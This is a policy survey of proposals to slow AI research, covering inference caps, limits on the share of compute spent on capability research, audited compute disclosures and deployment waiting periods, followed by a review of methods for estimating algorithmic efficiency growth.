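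Epoch AI's earlier median estimate for OpenAI was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day's work. An estimate based on human thinking speed is about 240,000 tokens, while one based on GPT-5's performance on METR's software tasks is 800,000 to 8 million. Dividing OpenAI's inference compute by the estimated computing speed of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. A regulator who set a cap in FLOP might therefore not know, even to within a factor of ten, how many automated researchers the cap allowed.

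### Why cap inference

An inference cap, like a cap on total compute, directly limits the research workforce. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Removing 90% of the compute that runs automated researchers would likewise reduce their number, their speed, or both.

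The cap would restrict research more if the first automated researchers had to reason at length. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if developers improve models by giving them more inference per task instead of more training. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. In our example, they could run 20,000 copies instead of 2 million. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might even cost more to run than people cost to employ.

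Extra inference can also get round a training limit. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows, could perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times its normal inference. This works only on some tasks, and many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase. An inference cap would also limit how often a company could do this.

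Some training also involves running models. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go. The current model played 25,000 games against itself, running the network repeatedly to look ahead. The developers then trained the model to predict the results of this slower search, and repeated the process. After 4.9 million games, the model played far better than any human. Ord suggests that a similar cycle might rapidly improve language models, though it could also stall early.

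Inference's share of reinforcement learning depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If developers train on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But if chips achieve 10% of their peak speed while generating and 30% while learning, generation takes half the chip time. Inference's share rises by both measures if developers discard many attempts or use other models to grade them. An inference cap could therefore slow reinforcement learning considerably if it counted model runs inside training jobs.

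### Proposals and objections

Most of the proposals closest to an inference cap call for monitoring or powers to intervene rather than a ceiling. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track when a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute by some margin. It accepts that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the companies would have to learn something about what the compute was for.

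The threshold would also have to apply to each customer or project separately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI performs about 10²⁵ FLOP of inference a day, so in three days it uses as much compute as a GPT-4o-sized training run. If the threshold applied to all users' inference combined, every popular model would soon pass it.

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to develop ways to control how fast automated research increases. One option is the power to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments may need to monitor inference if enough of it could make a model dangerous, though they might already be monitoring the large clusters this would require.

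If automated research passed a risk threshold, Fist and colleagues would use incentives to move companies' compute from the risky work to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Some of these uses would require more inference, so a cap on all inference would obstruct part of the plan.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that limits based on inference compute aren't enough for advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several organisations can run parts of the same task, perhaps without knowing about one another, and an agent can reuse another agent's earlier results. Agents that keep learning also make it harder to separate inference from training. This last problem is more serious within a single company's research department,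 because AI research constantly alternates between running models and training them. Having work split across organisations is less of a concern there, since the company controls all the copies.

### How companies could absorb a cap

A fixed cap allows more automated researchers as models need less compute to run. *Anthropic's Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (The Information, June 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal optimisations had cut inference costs by more than half. If the savings came from using less compute, a company under a fixed cap could have more than doubled its automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. To keep the automated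 workforce constant, a regulator would have to cut the permitted compute by 99% over those months or years.

As with an aggregate cap, ordinary use may shrink long before research does. Suppose 10% of the 2 million copies in our example do research and the rest serve customers. If a regulator halves the total, the company can keep all 200,000 researchers and cut customer service from 1.8 million copies to 800,000. Research would have to shrink only if the regulator removed more than 90% of the company's inference compute.

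Limiting researchers achieves little if experiments are the scarce input. With the production function used earlier and ρ at −0.2, removing 90% of research labour slows progress by a factor of 3.6 at today's level of labour. Once labour has grown a millionfold, the same cut slows progress by only 16%. A sensible company in that position would already have moved some chips from running researchers to running experiments, so a cap on research inference might not constrain it.

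*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models all compute for capability research as a single input and assumes that quadrupling it doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a 90% cut slows progress by a factor of about 3.2. A cap on inference alone would have a smaller effect, because the company could use the freed chips for experiments. If automated researchers and experiments started with equal numbers of chips and mattered equally in a Cobb–Douglas function, moving 90% of the researchers' chips to experiments would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 3.2 to 2.3.

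Some evidence suggests that companies can move compute quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. This was one week at one company, and the restrictions were meant to improve security, not to slow research. Still, a cap that covered only some uses of chips would probably cause similar shifts.

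### What the law covers and which tools exist

Existing compute thresholds don't address the compute that runs automated researchers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, none of which imposes duties for inference. The EU's law does apply to models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but according to Ansari nobody has worked out what those obligations mean for inference. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure.

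Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference by how soon they could be ready. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already sell or use, although often for billing or preventing abuse. The tools most relevant to a cap are among them:

| Tool | What it could do for a cap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Count the tokens in each request, including hidden reasoning | In use |
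| Account identity and request records | Show who ran the model | In use |
| Rate limits | Restrict how much each user can run | In use |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Let outsiders check which model ran | About 2–3 years |
| Certificates for each output | Link an output to its input and model | About 5–10 years |
| Energy metering for each request | Check reported use against electricity | Speculative |

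Ansari considers seven tools central to regulation within one country: token accounting, account identity, rate limits, access licences, output filters, restrictions on where models run, and the power to switch off a deployment. Verification methods such as secure hardware become more important in an international agreement, because countries can set up a shared authority to check the results.

These ratings mostly reflect one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the tools and gave five the same rating. "In use" means only that the basic technology exists, not that a regulator could trust the resulting figures.

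That distinction matters especially for automated research, because providers designed token accounting and rate limits to control their customers, while a cap on research would have to control the providers themselves. Ansari rates each tool against developers of low, medium and high capability who try to evade the rules, but marks 45 of the 60 ratings as not applicable. No tool is adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware, and only three offer partial protection. An AI company could therefore supply most of the necessary data now, but outsiders would have trouble checking it.

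### Capping all inference or only research use

To enforce a cap on all inference, a regulator would have to measure the operations used to run models on every chip that a company owns or rents. Counting tokens wouldn't be enough, since a token from a large model can take many times more computation than one from a small model. The regulator would need both the number of tokens from each model and the operations per token. It wouldn't need to know the purpose of each request, but it would need rules on whether to count model runs inside training, tests and the production of training data. If those didn't count, a company could reclassify much of its inference as training. Counting every operation would avoid this problem, but it would turn the rule into an aggregate cap.

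A cap on internal research use would spare customers, but it would require information about each job's purpose. The company would have to record who or what started the job, which project it served and whether another AI system used the result. OpenAI already collects some of this information. In *Research acceleration*, it sorts the tokens from its researchers' coding agents into six kinds of activity, such as designing experiments, building code and analysing results. The data cover most of the researchers' use of these agents.

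Monitoring a company's own research raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring the public. Ansari compares checks on individual customer requests to communications surveillance. With internal monitoring, the difficulty is deciding which work counts as research. An agent that reduces the number of chips needed to serve customers also makes automated researchers cheaper to run. A company might describe capability research as product engineering or safety work, or do the research as an ordinary customer of another company's model. Inspectors would need access to job records and probably to some of the code. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors or supervisors inside certain companies.

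A cap on research use looks better targeted, and there may still be room to set one without disrupting current work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Even with 10,000 employees, it would be using 31,000 agent-workdays a day. The 2 million copies in our example could supply 6 million by working around the clock. A cap at ten times the current level, or 310,000, would let researchers use many more agents and still rule out about 95% of that potential workforce. But that room could disappear quickly, since Epoch AI estimated that the value of this use was doubling about every month. If agent-workdays grew at that rate, they would reach the cap in a little over three months and the full 6 million in about eight.

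## Limits on the share of compute spent on AI research

A company can get around a cap on research inference by moving chips to experiments, and a cap on total compute may hurt its customers before it hurts its research. Several proposals from 2026 try to avoid both problems by letting companies own any number of chips but limiting how much of that compute can go to making AI more capable, whether through experiments, training runs or automated researchers. The earliest proposal limits the amount of research compute, while later ones limit its share of the total.

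### A cap, a tax and a limit on single runs

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, June 2026) proposes three layers of restrictions. A hard cap would limit the total compute each company could use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their research compute, starting at a level high enough to exempt small developers. A per-run threshold would serve as a backstop.

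Calero thinks the hard cap suits dangers that could appear suddenly, such as humans losing control of an AI system, because it fixes the amount of research compute regardless of what companies would pay for more. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually with AI's abilities. It makes all but the most valuable research too expensive, but it weakens over time because companies will pay more for compute as better algorithms make it more useful. The per-run threshold stops a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one training run. It also takes effect sooner than limits on research, which take a while to affect the models that companies build.

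Calero would measure research compute in FLOP, including failed runs. Compute counts as research if the company controls it and the results help its R&D in some way, and this includes paid access to others' models. By this test, generating training data counts, but using AI for the company's accounts probably doesn't. Regulators would rely mainly on companies' internal records, because companies already have to track their compute carefully. They could roughly check these records by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. A company could earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress safely.

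Calero doesn't suggest a level for the cap or estimate how much it would slow progress. A cap at a company's current research compute would match the freeze in the simulations, and a cap at a tenth of that would match the tenfold cut, which slowed progress about sixfold in the median case. But a cap on each company would hold back only the largest ones, so smaller competitors could catch up, and all of them could still learn from published research.

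### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August, the AI Futures Project published a proposal for pacing frontier AI development in the US that would limit capability research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. For example, if at least 70% had to go to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, at most 5% would be left for capability research. The government would adjust the shares as it measured how fast AI was improving.

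These minimums would drastically change companies' priorities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's own accounts to put paying customers' share of its compute spending at no more than 27–38%. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

Independent auditors, with about as much access as a privileged employee, would check each company's compute shares. They would have to confirm that the compute reported as serving customers actually did. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and stop buying AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a company could meet its minimum share for customers with work that also produced training data.

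The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they did with the compute allocated to safety research. This mostly avoids the need to define capability research, which the Project thinks regulators would find very hard because much research advances both safety and capability. A company that used the safety allocation to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors.

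The drawback is that companies may keep their best algorithms out of published safety research, which would make the research less relevant to the models they use. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of around 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the minimum once the system seemed to work.

To model the slowdown, the AI Futures Project assumes that the minimums take effect once AI has fully automated software engineering. It also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would, so the effective research share is 10%. This is an 85% cut for a company that used to spend two thirds of its compute on capability research. If total compute stayed constant, the formula for N would give roughly a fourfold slowdown, using the β of about 1.7 that matches the median simulation.

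The customer minimum causes most of the slowdown in capability research. If the law required only that 25% of compute go to safety, a company could take the chips from its customers rather than from capability research. Gan finds that taking them from customers could work surprisingly well. The model uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period and the company does much of the extra safety work early, the risk falls to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more.

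These results depend on assumed numbers, including how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, and on the initial share of compute spent on research. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, taking chips from research reduces risk with less harm to customers than taking chips from customers. Anthropic may already be above 64%, since at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, although some of that spending may not have been capability research.

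### Audited disclosures and a 15% cap

The most detailed plan came in November from Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* would first have companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute, and then limit the share that goes to capability research.

Each company would log every job on its chips in a database. For each job, it would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible, plus details specific to the kind of work, such as the code, datasets and any AI agents involved in a research job. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.

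Larsen and Dean define capability work as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of this. They also count work done for customers if the company later trains on it. They admit that many cases are unclear, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition.

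The next table shows their example of a company's compute before and after such a shift. The share spent on AI research in the second column is slightly above the 15% cap they use to estimate the delay.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
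| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the company has to find customers for about two and a half times as much compute. That might be possible, since Gan reports that Anthropic says demand for its compute has usually exceeded its supply.

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as non-capability work. An independent auditor would verify each report. The reports could start as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move into financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. Companies might still misreport their compute, but Larsen and Dean think additional auditing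 measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the treaty proposed by MIRI. They published the plan quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

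The disclosures may be more useful than the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule for slowing AI, except switching off the chips, needs similar records because inspectors have to know how a company uses all of its compute. Lifland also prefers limits on software research to rules that only delay training runs, since better algorithms would accumulate during the delay and could cause a sudden jump once training resumed.

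Limits on inputs such as compute have some political appeal, which Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, attributes to how easy they are to measure and agree on. Leicht credits Mark Zuckerberg with getting people excited about the idea by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to inference. But Leicht thinks such limits look fairly easy to game, and proposes eventually combining them with required safety standards and direct limits on the speed of progress.

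### Moving compute only when research becomes dangerous

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want to restrict less research, and only under certain conditions. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once companies passed a threshold, they would have incentives to move compute and staff to safer work, such as customer service and preparing society for more capable AI.

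The plan doesn't specify what a threshold would measure. It might be the speed of automated research or the particular abilities that companies were trying to develop. Ordinary capability research wouldn't count unless it belonged to one of the dangerous categories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would write guidelines for managing rapid capability growth. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center.

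Fist and colleagues do not project how much the limits would slow progress, which could still be much faster than today. They would aim to prevent, for example, daily jumps as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They hope that people who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is could still agree on thresholds, since sceptics expect companies never to reach them.

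This would do little harm if the sceptics are right. If they are wrong, the government would have to notice that a company had passed a threshold and then move the company's compute before research got much faster. Fist and colleagues themselves ask how long policymakers would have. A research-share cap already in force doesn't depend on anyone recognising when to act.

### A fixed share of growing compute

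The main weakness of a research-share cap is that it lets research compute grow as companies add chips. Suppose a company starts with a million chips and doubles its compute every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A 15% cap initially allows the company to use 150,000 chips for research. After a year, its total compute is equivalent to 4 million of the original chips, so the same cap allows research to use the equivalent of 600,000, or 60% of the company's initial compute.

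If the company was spending 66% of its compute on capability work before the cap, as in Larsen and Dean's example, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. After that, it stays about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay. To keep research at 150,000 chips, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share every six months, to 3.75% after a year.

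Gan's model makes it possible to compare this with an absolute cap. It starts when AI has automated coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months without restrictions. Progress follows the equation

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

F is the current level of capability, φ is how productive research is at that level, x is the research share and K is total compute. Since φ depends only on capability, the company reaches the endpoint once the sum of √(x × K) over time reaches a fixed total. Gan calculates that halving the research share delays the endpoint by 7.5 months if compute is constant, but by only 4.1 months if it doubles every six months. The delay is shorter when compute grows because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

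The same equation gives the following results for a company that starts with a research share of 66% and doubles its total compute every six months.

| Rule | Research compute after one year, relative to the starting total | After two years | Time to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 264% | 1,056% | 18 months |
| Research limited to a 15% share | 60% | 240% | 27 months |
| Research limited to a 10% share | 40% | 160% | 30 months |
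| Research frozen at its starting amount | 66% | 66% | 32 months |
| Research limited to 15% of the starting total | 15% | 15% | 66 months |

Capping research at a 15% share of compute delays the endpoint by nine months, whereas an absolute cap that starts at the same 15% delays it by four years. Even freezing research compute at its starting amount causes a longer delay than either share cap.

The square root is an assumption, and it makes large cuts in research compute less effective than in the AI Futures Model. Both kinds of cap might therefore cause longer delays than the table shows.

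The gap between the two kinds of cap is much smaller if the explosion is fast, because a company's compute doesn't have time to grow much in a few months. If the explosion would take four months without restrictions, the same equation gives about 7.5 months with a 15% share cap and 9.4 months with the absolute cap. Switching to an absolute cap therefore helps most when progress is fairly slow, and neither cap gives governments much time in the most dangerous case.

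Share caps have some practical advantages. A company can't get a larger allowance by splitting itself in two, because 15% of each half adds up to 15% of the whole. With an absolute cap on each company, splitting doubles the allowance unless regulators count the two halves together. A share cap also limits large and small companies to the same proportion of their compute, so it doesn't specifically help smaller companies catch up with the leaders. Companies can also keep building data centres for their customers, which probably makes the rule easier to accept.

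This last advantage also creates a bad incentive. For every 85 chips a company adds for customers, safety work or other permitted uses, it is allowed to add 15 for capability research. A company that wants to do more research can therefore expand its customer business, even if the extra customers bring in little profit. A fixed cap on research compute would limit this growth more effectively than Larsen and Dean's rule, because the cap wouldn't rise with sales.

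### When the extra time comes

The AI Futures Project also objects to its own proposal because it expects a constant share to add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research.

This is because each doubling in an accelerating process takes less time than the one before. In the earlier example with r at 2, ten doublings of software efficiency take 3.3 months, and the first three take two thirds of that time. If a cap makes every doubling take three times as long, it adds two months to the first doubling but less than three days to the tenth. If the company's total compute is growing, a cap on the share spent on research delays the later doublings even less, because the company has more research chips by then.

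Time at lower capability levels still has some value. The AI Futures Project notes that it might limit how much competitors can steal or distil from the leading models. In August, however, the group thought it would be better in principle to limit risk, as assessed by outside experts, because that could slow companies more as their systems became more dangerous. Such a rule would rely on experts' judgement of risks that nobody knows how to measure well.

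Another of its August options would let companies do research only with AI models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the minimum compute shares would at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones. When AI is improving quickly, the newest permitted model is much further behind the best one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a similar speed limit with a much shorter wait, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began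 in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. On these estimates, a 15% research-share cap would cause a considerably longer delay than a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate compute caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods in general, but would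 prefer to combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period slows it more later on.

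## How algorithmic efficiency is measured and how far estimates differ

How much delay any of these rules would provide depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from each model's training compute, capability and release date. Epoch AI points out that companies often keep training compute secret, and that capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any given test.

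### Fitting loss to compute and date

The oldest method for language models uses loss. For each token of a test text, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculate its negative natural logarithm. The average over all tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model scores 0.69 on a token if it gave the right answer a probability of 50%, and 0.22 if it gave it 80%, so lower is better.

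The familiar figure of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI of 231 language models, released between 2012 and 2023. The researchers started from a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. The study represents progress by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the model's release date, so each parameter and token counts for more in later models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if a year of progress makes each parameter count for 1.5 times as much and each token for 1.9 times as much, efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.85.

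The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Two years earlier, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had found a similar rate for image recognition, with efficiency doubling every nine months.

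The main weakness of this model is that progress depends only on the date, so all companies have equally good algorithms at any moment. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Compute has also grown as algorithms have improved, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards.

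### Matching an old model with less compute

Researchers can measure gains in algorithmic efficiency without a scaling law. They pick a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and note how much compute the first model to reach it used. They then find later models that reached the same level with less compute and draw a line through the most efficient ones. The slope of the line gives the annual gain.

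MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up algorithmic progress at roughly 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. The high end of the usual range comes from this estimate.

These estimates can be unreliable because the line often passes through only a handful of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year. When they applied the method to ten overlapping bands of capability, the estimated gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

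Comparisons over longer periods are less erratic. Epoch AI calculates that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used similar training compute. But this estimate comes from one pair of models and one test.

### A common scale built from many benchmarks

A benchmark is usually informative for only a year or two. Old models all fail a hard one, and new models all pass an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. It assumes that

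score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2, a model scores 73% when its capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 98% when it is two units above.

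The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with fewer than four scores. They then fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to all the scores at once, without using release dates or compute. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60, GPT-4o's is 1.77, o3's is 2.51 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

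Turning this into an efficiency estimate takes a second equation:

C = k × ln F + b

If the quality of the algorithms and data, b, rises by Δb in a year, the training compute F needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Here k is how much capability rises with more compute.

Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

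The average hides a large disagreement between the families:

| Family used to find k | k | Annual rise in b | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. Compute accounts for less of past progress, so algorithms must account for more, and each unit of progress is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They give the overall range as a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

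Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much. Tracking b among the models with the best algorithms for their date, whatever their size, raises the central estimate to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the figure for the most capable models to 2.7. That is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better algorithms, and this method counts some of the algorithmic gains as gains from compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and date gives 20. Estimates from the same scores therefore range from about 3 to 20 times a year, before accounting for statistical error.

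Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale can also help detect whether progress is speeding up, though not very reliably. In the original data, the growth rate of frontier capability nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also gave false positives in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration.

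Even a real acceleration in the index can be hard to interpret. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while progress in Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR tentatively attributes Anthropic's acceleration mostly to AI doing research, but it might instead come from large-scale reasoning training, with the gain arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

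### Retraining with old and new algorithms

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train an old design and a new one at several sizes, plot performance against compute for each, and find how much more compute the old design needs to match the new one. Because researchers run the training themselves, they know exactly how much compute each run used and can change one thing at a time.

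This method gives the lowest estimates. According to Epoch AI, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which compared LSTMs with Transformers, imply an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year at around 10²³ FLOP. Patel and Han measured separate gains from data and model designs, which multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

Both studies used tiny models, which may partly explain the low figures. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and spreading it over many chips. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly needs such improvements, so the experiment captures little of their benefit. Patel and Han couldn't compare losses because their models were trained on different data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier.

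AI companies can do something similar at full scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at their method and illustrates it with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, and concludes that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient.

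Some of that gain might appear only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove this effect, the company would use the new algorithms to train a model with the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. This second figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the two figures would usually be close, because companies probably repeat the comparison every few months, when training runs have grown only a little. He would like companies to publish the data needed to check this.

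### Where the range comes from

*The Closing Window* is one source of the range of 3 to 60 times a year, but its two ends measure different things:

| Estimate | Method | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Loss fitted to compute and date | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8–5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | Common capability scale | The most capable models | 6 times (1–50) |
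| Ho and colleagues | Common capability scale | The models with the best algorithms | 9 times (3–40) |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16–60 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining | Model design and training at about 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Patel and Han | Retraining | Model design and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9 times |

The most important difference is between reaching a new frontier and catching up with an old one. Suppose a company is the first to build a model with some capability, using 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, its algorithms are four times as efficient, so it could reach the same capability with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, a competitor matches the original model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 40-fold reduction, by training a small model on the original's outputs, copying published techniques and concentrating on the tasks that matter.

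Both figures would be correct. The fourfold gain is a better guide to what the leading company can build next, since that company can't train on the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet. For estimating how soon others can reproduce what already exists, the 40-fold gain is more useful. Catch-up estimates can also overstate efficiency gains, because the first model to reach a given level rarely uses as little compute as it could have.

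Some estimates agree surprisingly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the Epoch AI figure with a guess of about 4 times a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The agreement may be partly luck, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based estimate doesn't use the same kind of data as a study of training loss. The error bars in Epoch AI's wider survey range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess there, including post-training, is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

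### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate algorithmic efficiency without the leading companies' own measurements. Then Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress.

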